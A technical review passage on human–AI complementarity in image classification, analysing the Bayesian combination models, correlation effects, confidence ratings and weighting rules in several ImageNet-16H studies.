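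Two people were also more accurate than one. That gain must come from the confidence ratings, because the model uses the same parameters for everyone and has no other basis for choosing between two people's labels. If two equally accurate people settled their disagreements by coin toss, they would be right exactly as often as one person alone. The model instead uses the ratings to choose the more confident person's label, which is more often right.

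The estimated correlations help explain why mixed pairs did well.

| Pair | Latent correlation at noise 80 | Value used for the zone of complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Person and network | about 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Two people | about 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Two networks | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.71 |

The values in the last column roughly match the correlations that the model inferred, and the researchers used them to predict when a hybrid pair should win.

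People give a single rating and networks give 16 probabilities, but this difference does not appear to explain the low correlation for mixed pairs. The pattern stayed the same when Steyvers and colleagues reduced each network's output to one confidence score and sorted the scores into a few levels, like the human ratings. The estimates that involve people are less certain than those for two networks, because one rating gives little information about the scores behind it. The high correlation between networks is less surprising, because all five are convolutional and were trained on the same database.

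*Tell Me Why* (2025) gives a formula that shows roughly how much these differences matter. It applies to a choice between two answers when the evidence follows a bell curve. If two labellers are equally good and their evidence has correlation ρ, the logarithm of their combined odds is the sum of the logarithms of their individual odds, multiplied by 1/(1 + ρ). For example, if each labeller's evidence alone makes "bear" four times as likely as "dog", the combined odds are 16 to 1 when the two are independent. They fall to about 8 to 1 with a correlation of 0.33, as for a person and a network, and to about 5.5 to 1 with a correlation of 0.62, as for two people.

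### The accuracy formula

Steyvers and colleagues also derived the accuracy that each kind of pair should reach. For L possible labels,

A = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) φ(x − r) dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The integral is the probability that one score with an average of r is higher than L − 1 competing scores with an average of zero. The pair's answer is right when the true label's combined score beats all the others.

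With 16 labels, a pair's accuracy depends only on its sensitivity, r. An r of 2 gives an accuracy of 59%, 2.5 gives 75%, 3 gives 87% and 3.5 gives 94%. Accuracy always rises with r, so the pair with the higher r is more accurate.

The formulas for r are simplest if b is zero and d stands for a/σ, a single labeller's own sensitivity:

- two people: r_HH = d_H √(2/(1 + ρ_HH))
- two networks: r_MM = d_M √(2/(1 + ρ_MM))
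- a person and a network: r_HM = √((d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM d_H d_M)/(1 − ρ_HM²))

The formulas for the pure pairs assume that both members are equally good. If the person and the network are also equally good, the mixed pair's formula takes the same form, d√(2/(1 + ρ_HM)). The mixed pair then outperforms both pure pairs if and only if its correlation is lower than both of theirs, as it is in these data.

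More correlation always lowers the accuracy of a pair of people or a pair of networks. For a mixed pair, it lowers accuracy only while ρ_HM is smaller than the ratio of the weaker sensitivity to the stronger, and raises it beyond that point. For example, if a person has a sensitivity of 2 and a network has a sensitivity of 0.4, the network adds nothing at a correlation of 0.2, and r is 2. At a correlation of 0.6, r rises to 2.24 and accuracy rises from 59% to 67%.

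This happens because the weak network's scores are mostly noise that the person shares. If the distortion makes a bear look like a dog to both of them, the network's high score for "dog" is a sign of the distortion, so an ideal rule subtracts part of that score from the person's score. The rule therefore treats a high network score for a label as evidence against that label. This works in theory, but it requires an accurate estimate of the correlation and would be hard to justify to anyone who has to rely on the result.

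### The zone of complementarity against pairs

The formulas show how far apart a person and a network can be before one of the pure pairs wins. Let m be the network's average score for the true label divided by the person's, with equal variances, so that m = d_M/d_H. Using correlations of 0.33, 0.62 and 0.71, and measuring everything in units of d_H,

r_HH = 1.111, r_MM = 1.081m, r_HM = √((1 − 0.66m + m²)/0.891).

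A human–model pair beats two people if r_HM is above 1.111. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives m² − 0.66m − 0.100 > 0, which holds for m above 0.79. A human–model pair beats two models if r_HM is above 1.081m. The same steps give 1 − 0.66m − 0.042m² > 0, which holds for m below 1.39. So the human–model pair beats both when m is between about 0.79 and 1.39.

With the correlations estimated at noise 80 (0.4 for mixed pairs and 0.7 for both kinds of pure pair), the zone's lower limit stays at 0.79 and its upper limit falls to 1.27. If the person and the network were uncorrelated and the other correlations stayed at 0.62 and 0.71, the zone would stretch from 0.48 to 2.43 but, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, it would still have limits.

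They describe the zone as a relatively narrow band, but how narrow it looks depends on the units. The table below uses the integral above to convert the zone into accuracy, with people's accuracy taken from the 2021 study and the three correlations assumed to be the same at every noise level.

| Phase noise | People | Network accuracy at which the hybrid should win | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
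| 80 | 90.0% | 76% to 99% | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 70% to 98% | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| 110 | 77.0% | 60% to 95% | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| 125 | 60.2% | 45% to 83% | 77.9% | 72.9% |

The zone is 23 to 38 percentage points wide, and both well-trained networks from the 2021 study are inside it at every noise level. VGG-19 comes closest to the edge at noise 125, where it is almost 18 points more accurate than people. A network with no training on distorted images could easily fall below the zone. The table probably overstates the hybrid's performance somewhat at high noise, since the 2021 measurements suggest that people and networks become more dependent as the noise increases.

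To test the prediction, Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons, from four noise levels, four amounts of fine-tuning and 20 pairs of networks. Five networks form only ten different pairs, so each pair must count twice, with each network serving once as the person's partner. A comparison counted as a success if it showed complementarity against pairs on test data. They plot each outcome against the accuracy of the person and of the network, with the predicted zone shaded, but don't report how many comparisons succeeded. They conclude that people and networks need to perform at similar levels for the hybrid pair to outperform the other pairs.

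The 320 comparisons provide less evidence than 320 independent ones would, because they reuse four results for pairs of people, one for each noise level, and 80 results for human–network pairs. The theory assumes that the two networks in a pair are equally good, but some of the comparisons include mismatched networks. For example, a person paired with AlexNet may do worse than AlexNet paired with VGG-19 because VGG-19 is strong, even if AlexNet itself is within the zone.

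The later refit also raises doubt about whether the Bayesian model combined pairs of networks as well as it could. Yáñez and colleagues compared the model with a logistic regression that gives each team member one weight and multiplies it by that member's confidence. They held out all the labels for one image at a time and fitted the regression on the rest. At noise 80, the two methods were equally accurate for a person and a network, but the regression was more accurate for two networks. If the Bayesian model underperforms on pairs of networks, hybrids can beat those pairs more easily. However, the refit was not an exact copy. It simplified the choice step and kept only 25 draws from each of three sampling runs, which is very few.

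The regression also allowed larger teams. At noise 125, where most of the networks were more accurate than people, adding a person to one or two networks improved accuracy every time. This is good evidence that people still contribute when they are less accurate than the networks. It doesn't show whether adding a person helps more than adding another network, because the team with the person also had one more member.

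### The same model compared with individuals

The narrow band is a consequence of the demanding definition. Complementarity against individuals only requires r_HM to exceed the sensitivities of the person and the network alone, and the formula for a mixed pair can be rewritten as

r_HM² = d_H² + (d_M − ρd_H)²/(1 − ρ²).

The second term is a square divided by a positive number, so it cannot be negative, and the combination is never less sensitive than the person. Swapping the person and the network in the formula gives the same r_HM, so the combination is never less sensitive than the network either. It gains nothing over the stronger of the two only when the weaker one's sensitivity is exactly ρ times the stronger one's. With a correlation of 0.33, this happens at m = 0.33 and m = 3.03.

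The term d_M − ρd_H represents what the network can add to the person's score. Because the two labellers share some of their noise, part of the information the network appears to provide is predictable from the person's score, and subtracting ρd_H removes that part.

The next table shows a person with a sensitivity of 2, who is right on 59% of images, paired with each of three networks. The correlations are the same as before.

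| m | Network alone | Two people | Two networks | Person and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% | 67% | 35% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| 1.6 | 90% | 67% | 93% | 92% |

In all three rows, the person and the network together are more accurate than either alone. Only in the middle row are they also more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. With the weak network, a pair of people is more accurate than the mixed pair, and with the strong network, a pair of networks is.

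The relevant standard depends on what the second opinion costs. A hospital choosing between another radiologist and a network might accept 62% from the network over 67% from the radiologist if the network costs almost nothing. The comparison with pairs doesn't account for this difference in cost.

Guo and colleagues compare teams with individuals, but they cite the 2022 model as showing that complementarity requires low error correlation. The condition derived from that model compares pairs with other pairs, and it uses the correlation between hidden scores, which differs from the correlation between errors. Guo and colleagues also propose an error correlation above which no rule can beat the better individual. This seems to conflict with the Gaussian result, in which combining two equally accurate labellers improves accuracy whenever the correlation between their hidden scores is below one.

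### Why real combinations can still lose

The guarantee holds when both sensitivities and the correlation are known exactly. In practice, people have to estimate them, and small errors can eliminate a small gain. For example, if the person's sensitivity is 2, the network's is 1, and the correlation is 0.33, the best weights on their scores are about 5 to 1 in the person's favour.

| How the scores are weighted | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
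|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.00 | 59.5% |
| Ideal weights, about 5 to 1 | 2.03 | 60.6% |
| Weights that ignore the correlation, 2 to 1 | 1.99 | 59.1% |
| Equal weights | 1.84 | 54.1% |

Ignoring the correlation turns a one-point gain into a slight loss, and plain averaging lowers accuracy by more than five points. A one-point gain would also be hard to detect with this data set. The standard error of a 60% accuracy measured on 1,200 images is 1.4 points, although comparing two methods on the same images is somewhat more precise.

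If two labellers are equally good, ignoring the correlation between them makes the combined probability too extreme but doesn't change the combined answer, because the right weights are equal whatever the correlation is. Ignoring it does change answers when one labeller is better than the other.

The integral also assumes that the ideal rule has all 16 hidden scores from both labellers, but a real person provides only one label and one of three ratings. Information is therefore lost from both members of a human pair, one member of a mixed pair and neither member of a pair of networks. In practice, hybrids should beat two people somewhat more easily than the formula suggests, and two networks somewhat less easily. An ideal rule with less information still cannot do worse than the person or the network alone, because it could ignore one of them, but its gain will be smaller.

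The statistical model may also be wrong. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and the correlation may differ between clear and distorted images or between categories such as bears and bicycles. A rule fitted to one mix of images can then give the wrong weights for another.

People who combine the evidence in their heads can make further mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI help into the information it adds and the distortion from using it badly, for example by treating correlated evidence as independent. Help makes decisions worse when the distortion is larger than the added information.

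*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes this idea concrete by modeling evidence as separate cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If each has four equally useful cues and two are the same, the correct total is three-quarters of the sum of their separate log odds. A person who thinks there is no overlap uses the full sum and counts the shared cues twice. People can also trust the AI too much or too little, which changes the weight they give its evidence but not their own.

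### Predicting a group's vote from correlated answers

Kelly and colleagues extended the idea of correlated hidden scores to several experts and a network, for a different purpose. Their example is a hospital that treats the majority vote of its radiologists as the correct answer but cannot afford to ask all of them about every scan. Their program uses the network's probabilities to determine whether to ask an expert and whose opinion would be most useful, and stops when it can predict the majority vote with enough confidence. They assume that each expert's answer costs the same and the network's is free.

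The program learns how each expert's scores vary with the other experts' and with the network's. If two experts nearly always agree, the second one's answer adds little, so it makes more sense to ask a different expert. Learning this takes many parameters. With one network and three experts, there are 36 variances and covariances for three classes, and there would be 1,830 for 16 classes.

That is one reason the researchers' version of ImageNet-16H differs so much from the original. They merged the 16 classes into three (objects, animals and transport) and used AlexNet, which was right on 86.0% of the images. The public labels did not identify individual experts, so they pooled different participants' answers into three artificial experts, each right on about 92% of images. Each was weak in one of the three classes because the researchers deliberately picked minority answers for that class.

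On sets of 250 images, with the permitted error set at 1%, the program queried an average of 2.07 experts per image over the first 50 images and 1.32 over the last 50. It could predict the experts' vote without error, which neither of two older methods could do on these data. One of these methods extended the 2021 rule with a separate confusion matrix for each expert. It made mistakes even after querying all three experts, because it sometimes chose the label of the one who had been outvoted. Those choices were wrong as predictions of the vote, but the outvoted expert may well have given the true label.

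The program also handled a sudden increase in noise. The researchers tested it on 48 sequences in which the noise rose from 80 to 125 halfway through, and had it learn only from the latest 50 images. It consulted more experts right after the increase, then fewer as it adapted, while still predicting the vote correctly.

On two sets of medical images with real experts, the program needed fewer opinions than the better of the older methods to predict every vote correctly. With five radiologists available, it needed 2.55 opinions per chest X-ray, compared with 3.16 for the older method, and with three pathologists available, it needed 1.58 per colon image, compared with 1.82. These results are more persuasive than those on ImageNet-16H, where the researchers themselves built the experts' strengths and weaknesses into the data.

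## What confidence ratings and known error patterns add

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much accuracy their Bayesian model gains from the network's 16 probabilities, the person's confidence rating, and a record of the mistakes that people and networks tend to make. The network's probabilities helped most, adding about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. Confidence ratings and error records each added about 1.5 points, though ratings added less when the model had the network's probabilities.

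### Three ingredients, switched on and off

Suppose a person labels a distorted photograph "boat" and a network labels it "airplane". Steyvers and colleagues tested three kinds of extra information that could help to settle the disagreement:

- **A class-by-class error model** corrects for mistakes that people or networks tend to make on particular labels. If the network often calls boats airplanes and people rarely call airplanes boats, the picture is more likely to be a boat.
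- **Human confidence** is the person's rating of low, medium or high. A low rating makes "boat" less likely.
- **Model confidence** is the full set of 16 probabilities. If the network gave "airplane" 0.42 and "boat" 0.40, it barely disagrees with the person.

Switching each ingredient on or off gives eight versions of the model. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, averaged over the five networks.

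| Ingredients used | Noise 80 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| No error model | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| No human ratings | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| No model confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Model confidence only | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |

At noise 80, people alone classified 90.0% of images correctly, and adding a network without human confidence ratings, model confidence or the error model did not improve on that. Using just the error model raised accuracy to 90.1%, just human ratings to 90.3%, and just model confidence to 92.5%.

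### From log odds to percentage points

Steyvers and colleagues summarised the experiment with a regression on the log odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The effects were 0.257 for model confidence, 0.104 for human confidence and 0.101 for the error model.

Each effect is the full gain from adding an ingredient if the regression codes ingredients as 0 for absent and 1 for present, but only half the gain if it uses −1 and +1. The intercept is the log odds with no ingredients under the first coding, and close to the average over all eight versions under the second. The published intercept of 1.368 corresponds to an accuracy of 79.7%. This is closer to the 79.0% that the version with no ingredients averaged over the four noise levels than to the 83.1% average for all eight versions, so the coding must be 0 and 1.

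An effect of 0.257 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.29. This would raise an accuracy of 65% to about 71%, but an accuracy of 90% only to about 92%. The next table gives each ingredient's gain in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies by comparing the four versions with the ingredient to the four without it.

| Ingredient | Log-odds effect | Average gain | Gain at noise 80 | Gain at noise 125 |
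|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 0.257 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Human confidence | 0.104 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Error model | 0.101 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The regression's 1,152,000 observations come from far fewer human answers. The total matches six labels for each of the 4,800 images, with each label counted 40 times (five networks times eight versions). The published confidence intervals, such as 0.094 to 0.114 for human ratings, are probably too narrow if they treat the observations as independent. The consistency of the results is better evidence that the ingredients help. Adding an ingredient to a version raised accuracy in all 48 comparisons the experiment allows.

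Kerrigan and colleagues had also compared using a network's label with using its calibrated probabilities, and found a smaller benefit from the probabilities. With a record of people's errors but no human confidence ratings, the probabilities added between 0.3 and 3.0 points in their study, compared with 2.7 to 6.4 points in the matching versions of the 2022 experiment. The networks differed, and the 2022 averages include the weak AlexNet, so the exact size of the benefit will probably be different for other networks.

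### Why 16 probabilities carry more than one rating

A person's answer, one of 16 labels with a three-level confidence rating, can take only 48 forms. The network gives a nearly continuous number for each of the 16 labels, including those it did not choose. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why model confidence had the larger effect.

A confidence rating shows how much to trust the person's label but not which other label to consider. Suppose that people who choose "boat" with low confidence are right 40% of the time. The remaining 60% is divided among the other 15 labels, and with no other information, each gets 4%. The person may have been deciding between a boat and an airplane, but the rating does not record that. An error model recovers some of this information because it shows which classes people usually mistake for boats. But it gives the same alternatives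 for every picture labelled "boat", whereas the network's probabilities change from picture to picture.

Even together, human confidence ratings and an error model were less useful than the network's probabilities alone. At noise 125, the version with ratings and an error model was right on 70.1% of images, compared with 70.7% for the version with only the network's probabilities. The version with ratings and an error model was also less accurate at the other three noise levels.

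The experiment compared a network's 16 numbers with a person's single rating, so the amount of information differed as well as its source. The result therefore doesn't show that networks judge their own certainty better than people do. A fairer test would give the program a single three-level rating from each. People may also have much more detailed impressions than they can report. In the model that Nalisnick and colleagues use, many independent labels from one person for the same picture would reveal that person's private probabilities, but the program gets only one label.

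### Why the gains are larger on hard images

All three ingredients added more percentage points to accuracy at high noise, mainly because there were more mistakes to correct. Without any of them, the combination was wrong on 10.5% of images at noise 80 and 36.4% at noise 125. Using all three removed 36% of the errors at noise 80 and 31% at noise 125.

The importance of each ingredient changed somewhat with the noise level. Human ratings multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.08 at noise 80 and 1.13 at noise 125, and the error model by about 1.08 and 1.14. The multiplier for model confidence fell from about 1.40 to 1.30. Human ratings probably add less at lower noise because most people are both confident and right when a picture is clear, so their ratings vary little and seldom help settle a disagreement. When the noise is heavy, some pictures remain recognisable and others don't,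 and the ratings can help tell them apart.

### When ratings are worth collecting

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people's confidence ratings and the error model contribute about equally, and they recommend asking for ratings as a simple way to improve a combination. That conclusion holds for the average over all eight versions, but half of those versions discard the network's probabilities. In the four that keep them, ratings added 0.7 points on average and the error model added 1.3. In the four that discard them, ratings added about 2.4 points and the error model about 1.7.

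The ingredients often correct the same mistakes, so their gains overlap. At noise 125, model confidence alone added 7.1 points to the version with no ingredients, ratings alone added 5.0 and the error model alone added 3.8. These gains sum to 15.9 points, but using all three added only 11.2.

Ratings are therefore most useful when a network provides only a label, as some commercial systems do. If its probabilities are available, ratings add between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the noise and on whether there is an error model. That may still be worthwhile if a rating takes one click. A person has to rate every new image, whereas an error model needs a set of images with known answers at the start and then takes none of the person's time. Ratings are also more useful from people who are better at judging their own certainty.

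### Weighting each answer by its confidence

Yáñez and colleagues designed their logistic regression as a simpler alternative to the Bayesian model, which is slow and complicated to fit. Their paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, appeared in *Patterns* in November 2025.

With two possible labels, each team member contributes one number. Its size is the member's confidence and its sign depends on the chosen label, for example plus for "bear" and minus for "dog". The method multiplies each number by a weight for that member and adds the results:

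evidence = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

Here x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the person and the network, β_H and β_M are their weights, and β₀ is a constant. The probability of "bear" is 1/(1 + exp(−evidence)). The program estimates the weights from images with known answers, giving a large weight to a member whose confident answers are usually right and a small one to a member who adds little information beyond what the others provide.

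Suppose the constant is zero, the person's weight is 0.6 and the network's is 2. The network answers "bear" with a confidence of 0.86, which contributes 2 × 0.86 = 1.72. The person answers "dog" and rates their confidence on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Person's rating of "dog" | Person's contribution | Total evidence | Probability of "bear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1.80 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
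| Medium | −1.20 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Low | −0.60 | 1.12 | 0.75 |

The combined answer is "dog" only if the person is highly confident. To add another network, the program adds one more term and fits the weights again. The new weights might be 0.6 for the person, 1.4 for the original network and 1.2 for the new one. If the new network answered "bear" with a confidence of 0.60, the evidence against a highly confident "dog" would be −1.80 + 1.20 + 0.72 = 0.12. The probability of "bear" would be 0.53, so the two networks would narrowly outweigh the person.

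This form needs only three fitted numbers for a team of two. The logistic regression that Kerrigan and colleagues tried would need 288 for 16 classes, which is why it required so many labelled examples. With so few numbers, the simpler method can't model specific errors. It can capture that people are generally reliable, but not that they tend to mistake bears for dogs.

### Adding a less accurate person to the networks

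Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-16H with all five networks, each fine-tuned for one epoch. At noise level 80, combining a person with a network gave higher accuracy than either alone, and so did combining two networks.

At noise 125, adding a person improved all five single networks and all ten pairs of networks, even though most of the networks are more accurate than people.

An invented example shows how a less accurate member can help a team. Suppose two networks are each right on 75 of 100 images. They are both right on 65, both wrong on 15, and disagree on the remaining 20, where each is right ten times. If ties are broken at random, the pair gets 75 right on average. A person who is right on only 60 of the 100 images then joins them, and the team decides by majority vote. The person is right on 12 of the 20 images where the networks disagree. On the other eight, the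 person sides with the wrong network four times and chooses a third label four times. Those last four images remain tied between the networks, and a random choice gets two of them right on average. The team therefore averages 65 + 12 + 2 = 79 right. The person's mistakes on the other 80 images don't lower the score because the networks agree there and outvote the person.

### A test without confidence

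The researchers then repeated the test at noise 125 with every confidence rating set to 1, so that only the labels and the members' weights mattered. Teams with a person were about as accurate as before, and pairs of networks became slightly more accurate. The published p-value for that improvement is below 0.01, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.02.

Yáñez and colleagues explain that the networks' confidence scores were skewed towards high values. If a network is nearly always very confident, its confidence does little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They also tried a version that could learn to flatten each member's confidence, but it made no significant difference.

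The regression uses the network's probabilities much more crudely than the 2022 experiment did, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that experiment, where model confidence was the most useful ingredient. For 16 labels, the published formula calculates the evidence for each label separately, adding the network's probability for that label if the network chose it and subtracting it otherwise. If a network gives "bear" 0.50, "dog" 0.45 and "oven" 0.01, the formula assigns +0.50 to "bear", −0.45 to "dog" and −0.01 to "oven". It therefore penalises the runner-up far more than a label the network has almost ruled out. If the program follows the formula as printed, it misuses the information that made the 16 probabilities valuable in the Bayesian model.

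The test also provides little evidence about a person paired with one network. With equal confidences and one weight per member, the regression is a weighted vote, so the pair cannot be more accurate than its better member. A team of three can, because two members can outvote the third. Ten of the 15 teams with a person had three members, so the average could stay about the same even if the other five lost accuracy. This limit might not apply to the program the researchers ran, however, because an earlier version of the paper mentions multinomial regression for tasks with more than two labels. That method can learn separate weights for each class, which would give it a rough error model.

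The statistical test was not very sensitive either. It compared the average accuracy of the teams with and without confidence instead of measuring the change within each team, so the differences between weak and strong teams could hide a small but consistent benefit. The results show only that this regression gained little from confidence on these images, not that confidence has no value.

Yáñez and colleagues also tested the method on BrainBench, where neuroscience experts and language models try to tell a real research abstract from a version with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of Llama 2 models, even though the models were more accurate than the experts. This time, removing confidence made the combinations less accurate.

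### Cost and accuracy compared with the Bayesian model

The regression takes seconds on a desktop computer. In the earlier version of their paper, Yáñez and colleagues reported that the Bayesian model took 12 to 13 days to run on BrainBench. In the journal version, they describe it as orders of magnitude slower than the regression. Much of that time probably went on testing, because the researchers held out one case at a time and refitted the model for each. Fitting the model only once would take far less time.

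At noise 80, the regression was as accurate as the Bayesian model when combining a person with a network, and more accurate when combining two networks. The simpler method therefore saves a great deal of computing without a measurable loss of accuracy, at least at low noise.

Unlike the regression, the Bayesian model estimates the latent correlation and can include an error model. Steyvers and colleagues note that their framework also allows teams of any size, but they tested only pairs. The regression is much easier to use for larger teams because each new member adds only one weight.

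## Differences between people in accuracy and in knowing when they are right

Most of the rules described so far treat participants as interchangeable. Steyvers and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everyone because they had few observations of any one person. Suppose one person is right on 95% of the images they rate "high" confidence and another on only 75%. If both use that rating equally often, a shared model treats each person's "high" ratings as 85% reliable. The combined answer would then follow a network that is 88% likely to be right over either person, even though the first person is more likely to be right than the network.

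*On the Perception of Difficulty* uses ten randomly chosen ImageNet-16H images to show that participants reported different levels of confidence in classifying the same image. The average success rate on an image did not indicate how hard any one person found it.

Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, paired individual participants with each of the 20 network variants. They found that among equally accurate people, those whose confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones make better partners. The effect is probably real but modest, and 200 images per person are too few to measure it precisely. Guo and colleagues propose a limit on error correlation, but it does not hold in the standard Gaussian model.

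### Measuring how informative confidence is

Li and Steyvers measure metacognitive sensitivity with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Here is an invented participant who labels 200 images:

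| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy at this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Medium | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Low | 15 | 20 | 43% |

There are 150 × 50 = 7,500 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in 4,500 of these pairs, and the ratings tie in 2,100. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (4,500 + 1,050)/7,500 = 0.74.

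For the theory, Li and Steyvers assume that confidence c follows a bell curve after conversion to log odds, logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)). The curve has mean μ₁ for right answers, mean μ₀ for wrong ones, and the same standard deviation σ for both. Sensitivity is the distance between the two means in units of σ:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, and AUC = Φ(d/√2).

A d of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d of 2 to an AUC of 0.92. This d differs from the d_H and d_M of the Bayesian model, which describe how well a labeller separates the true label from the others.

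### When to follow the network

Li and Steyvers use a simple rule: for each image, take the answer of whichever member is more likely to be right. Let θ be the network's overall accuracy and c_M its confidence on one image. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds that the network is right are

logit(θ) + ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × (logit(c_M) − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2).

Now let c_H be the person's chance of being right, which the theory at first assumes is the same for every image. The rule should follow the network when the log odds above exceed logit(c_H). Setting the two equal and solving for the network's confidence gives the **switch-point** c*:

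logit(c*) = σ²(logit(c_H) − logit(θ))/(μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

If a person is right 75% of the time and a network is right 70% of the time, with μ₁ = 1, μ₀ = −1 and σ = 1, the switch-point is 0.53. At a confidence of 0.53, this network has a 75% chance of being right, so it is badly underconfident. The rule still works because it uses the known relation between the network's confidence and its accuracy, rather than treating the confidence as the probability of being right.

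The accuracy of the pair is the sum of the images on which the rule correctly follows the network and those on which it correctly follows the person:

A = θ[1 − Φ(r)] + c_H[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)], where r = (logit(c_H) − logit(θ))/d − d/2.

The next table applies this formula to 1,000 images. It pairs the same person with the network above and with a more accurate network whose confidence is less informative.

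| | 70% accurate, AUC 0.92 | 80% accurate, AUC 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the rule follows the network | 605 | 762 |
| Right answers among these | 566 | 636 |
| Images left to the person | 395 | 238 |
| Right answers among these | 296 | 179 |
| Total right | 862 | 815 |

The network that is ten points less accurate produces the more accurate pair when combined with a person, by almost five points. Its high-confidence answers are right 94% of the time, and the rule relies on the person for the other images, where the network's confidence is low. Li and Steyvers call such a case an inversion. Inversions disappear if the person is only guessing, because the rule should then always follow the network, and the pair's accuracy depends only on the network's.

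People are more confident about some images than others, so Li and Steyvers let c_H vary from image to image. They again assume that its log odds follow a bell curve, and they average the formula over that curve. Their approximation to this average came within 1% of the exact integral in their tests.

The theory has no term for correlation between the person and the network. In the table, the person is right on 75% of the 395 images that the 70% network is unsure about. But heavy distortion affects both, so those images are probably harder than average for the person too. If the person were right on only 65% of them, the total would fall from 862 to 823. The theory therefore tends to overstate the gain, especially when the same images are hard for both.

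### Pairing each participant with 20 networks

To test the theory, Li and Steyvers used the 200 images that each participant had labelled to build two calibration curves for each pair of person and network. One showed the person's accuracy at low, medium and high confidence, and the other showed the network's accuracy in each of ten equal ranges of top-label probability.

They then drew 2,000 images at random from the 200, with repeats. For each one, they compared the accuracy associated with the person's rating with the accuracy associated with the network's confidence, and took the answer with the higher accuracy. The pair's observed accuracy was the share of these answers that were right. They calculated the theory's prediction from four numbers estimated for the pair: the mean and spread of the person's confidence, and the network's accuracy and sensitivity. In a companion analysis, they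 swapped the roles of person and network to study the person's sensitivity.

Predicted and observed accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 in both analyses. Almost any reasonable theory would have produced a high correlation, because it would predict that accurate members make accurate pairs, and the pairs ranged from weak to strong. Li and Steyvers do not report how well the members' accuracies alone would have predicted the result. The predictions and observations also came from the same 200 images, so an unusually easy set would raise both.

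Their regressions are a more demanding test, because they estimate the effect of sensitivity while adjusting for the accuracy of both members.

| Whose sensitivity | Effect on observed accuracy | Effect on predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network's | 0.07 (standard error 0.013) | 0.15 (standard error 0.009) |
| Person's | 0.06 (standard error 0.006) | not reported |

If these coefficients are in ordinary AUC units, raising the network's sensitivity from an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 adds about 0.7 percentage points to the pair's observed accuracy, about half the 1.5 points the theory predicts. This shortfall could arise if people and the network find the same images difficult.

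The standard errors are probably too small. Li and Steyvers's regression on the networks' sensitivity accounted for repeated use of each participant but not of each network, and their regression on people's sensitivity did the reverse. Every person appears in 20 pairs, so 20 rows of data partly repeat the same information about that person's sensitivity. In the worst case, where the repeats add no information, the reported t-statistic of 10.59 for people would shrink to about 2.4, which is still evidence of an effect. The result for networks is less certain because there are only 20 network variants, built from five designs.

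### Accurate people and sensitive people

Li and Steyvers show individual results for VGG-19 after one epoch of fine-tuning. Participants' own accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 90%. Chance alone would not produce such a wide range, since the standard error of one person's accuracy over 200 images is about three percentage points.

Pairs with more accurate people tended to be more accurate. Li and Steyvers also split the participants at the median AUC and drew a trend line for each half. The line for the more sensitive half was higher, so at the same individual accuracy, people with more informative confidence tended to form better pairs with VGG-19. Some people even formed better pairs than more accurate people who were less sensitive. These reversals are weaker evidence than the trend lines, because some will appear by chance among so many noisy results.

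Inversions seem less likely when choosing between the networks in ImageNet-16H. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers report a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and AUC across the 20 network variants at noise 125, so the more accurate network is usually also the more informative one. This correlation also makes it hard for a regression to separate the effects of accuracy and AUC.

### How much 200 images can establish

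A participant with average accuracy gets about 157 of 200 images right and 43 wrong. With these numbers, the standard error for a true AUC of 0.75 is roughly 0.04. Two people who score 0.72 and 0.78 may therefore be equally sensitive, and a median split will put many participants in the wrong half. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true benefit of sensitivity could be larger than the regression estimate.

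The calibration curves have the opposite problem. Li and Steyvers used the same images to build the curves and to test the rule, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is. Suppose a network's confidence falls in a certain range on only four of the images, and that in the long run the network is right on 50% of images in that range and the person on 60%. The network has a 5 in 16 chance of getting at least three of the four right, in which case the rule will use the network's answer. On average, the rule would be right on 66% of the images used to build the curve but only 57% of new images, which is less than the person alone. Drawing 2,000 images from the same 200 does not help, because it only repeats each image about ten times.

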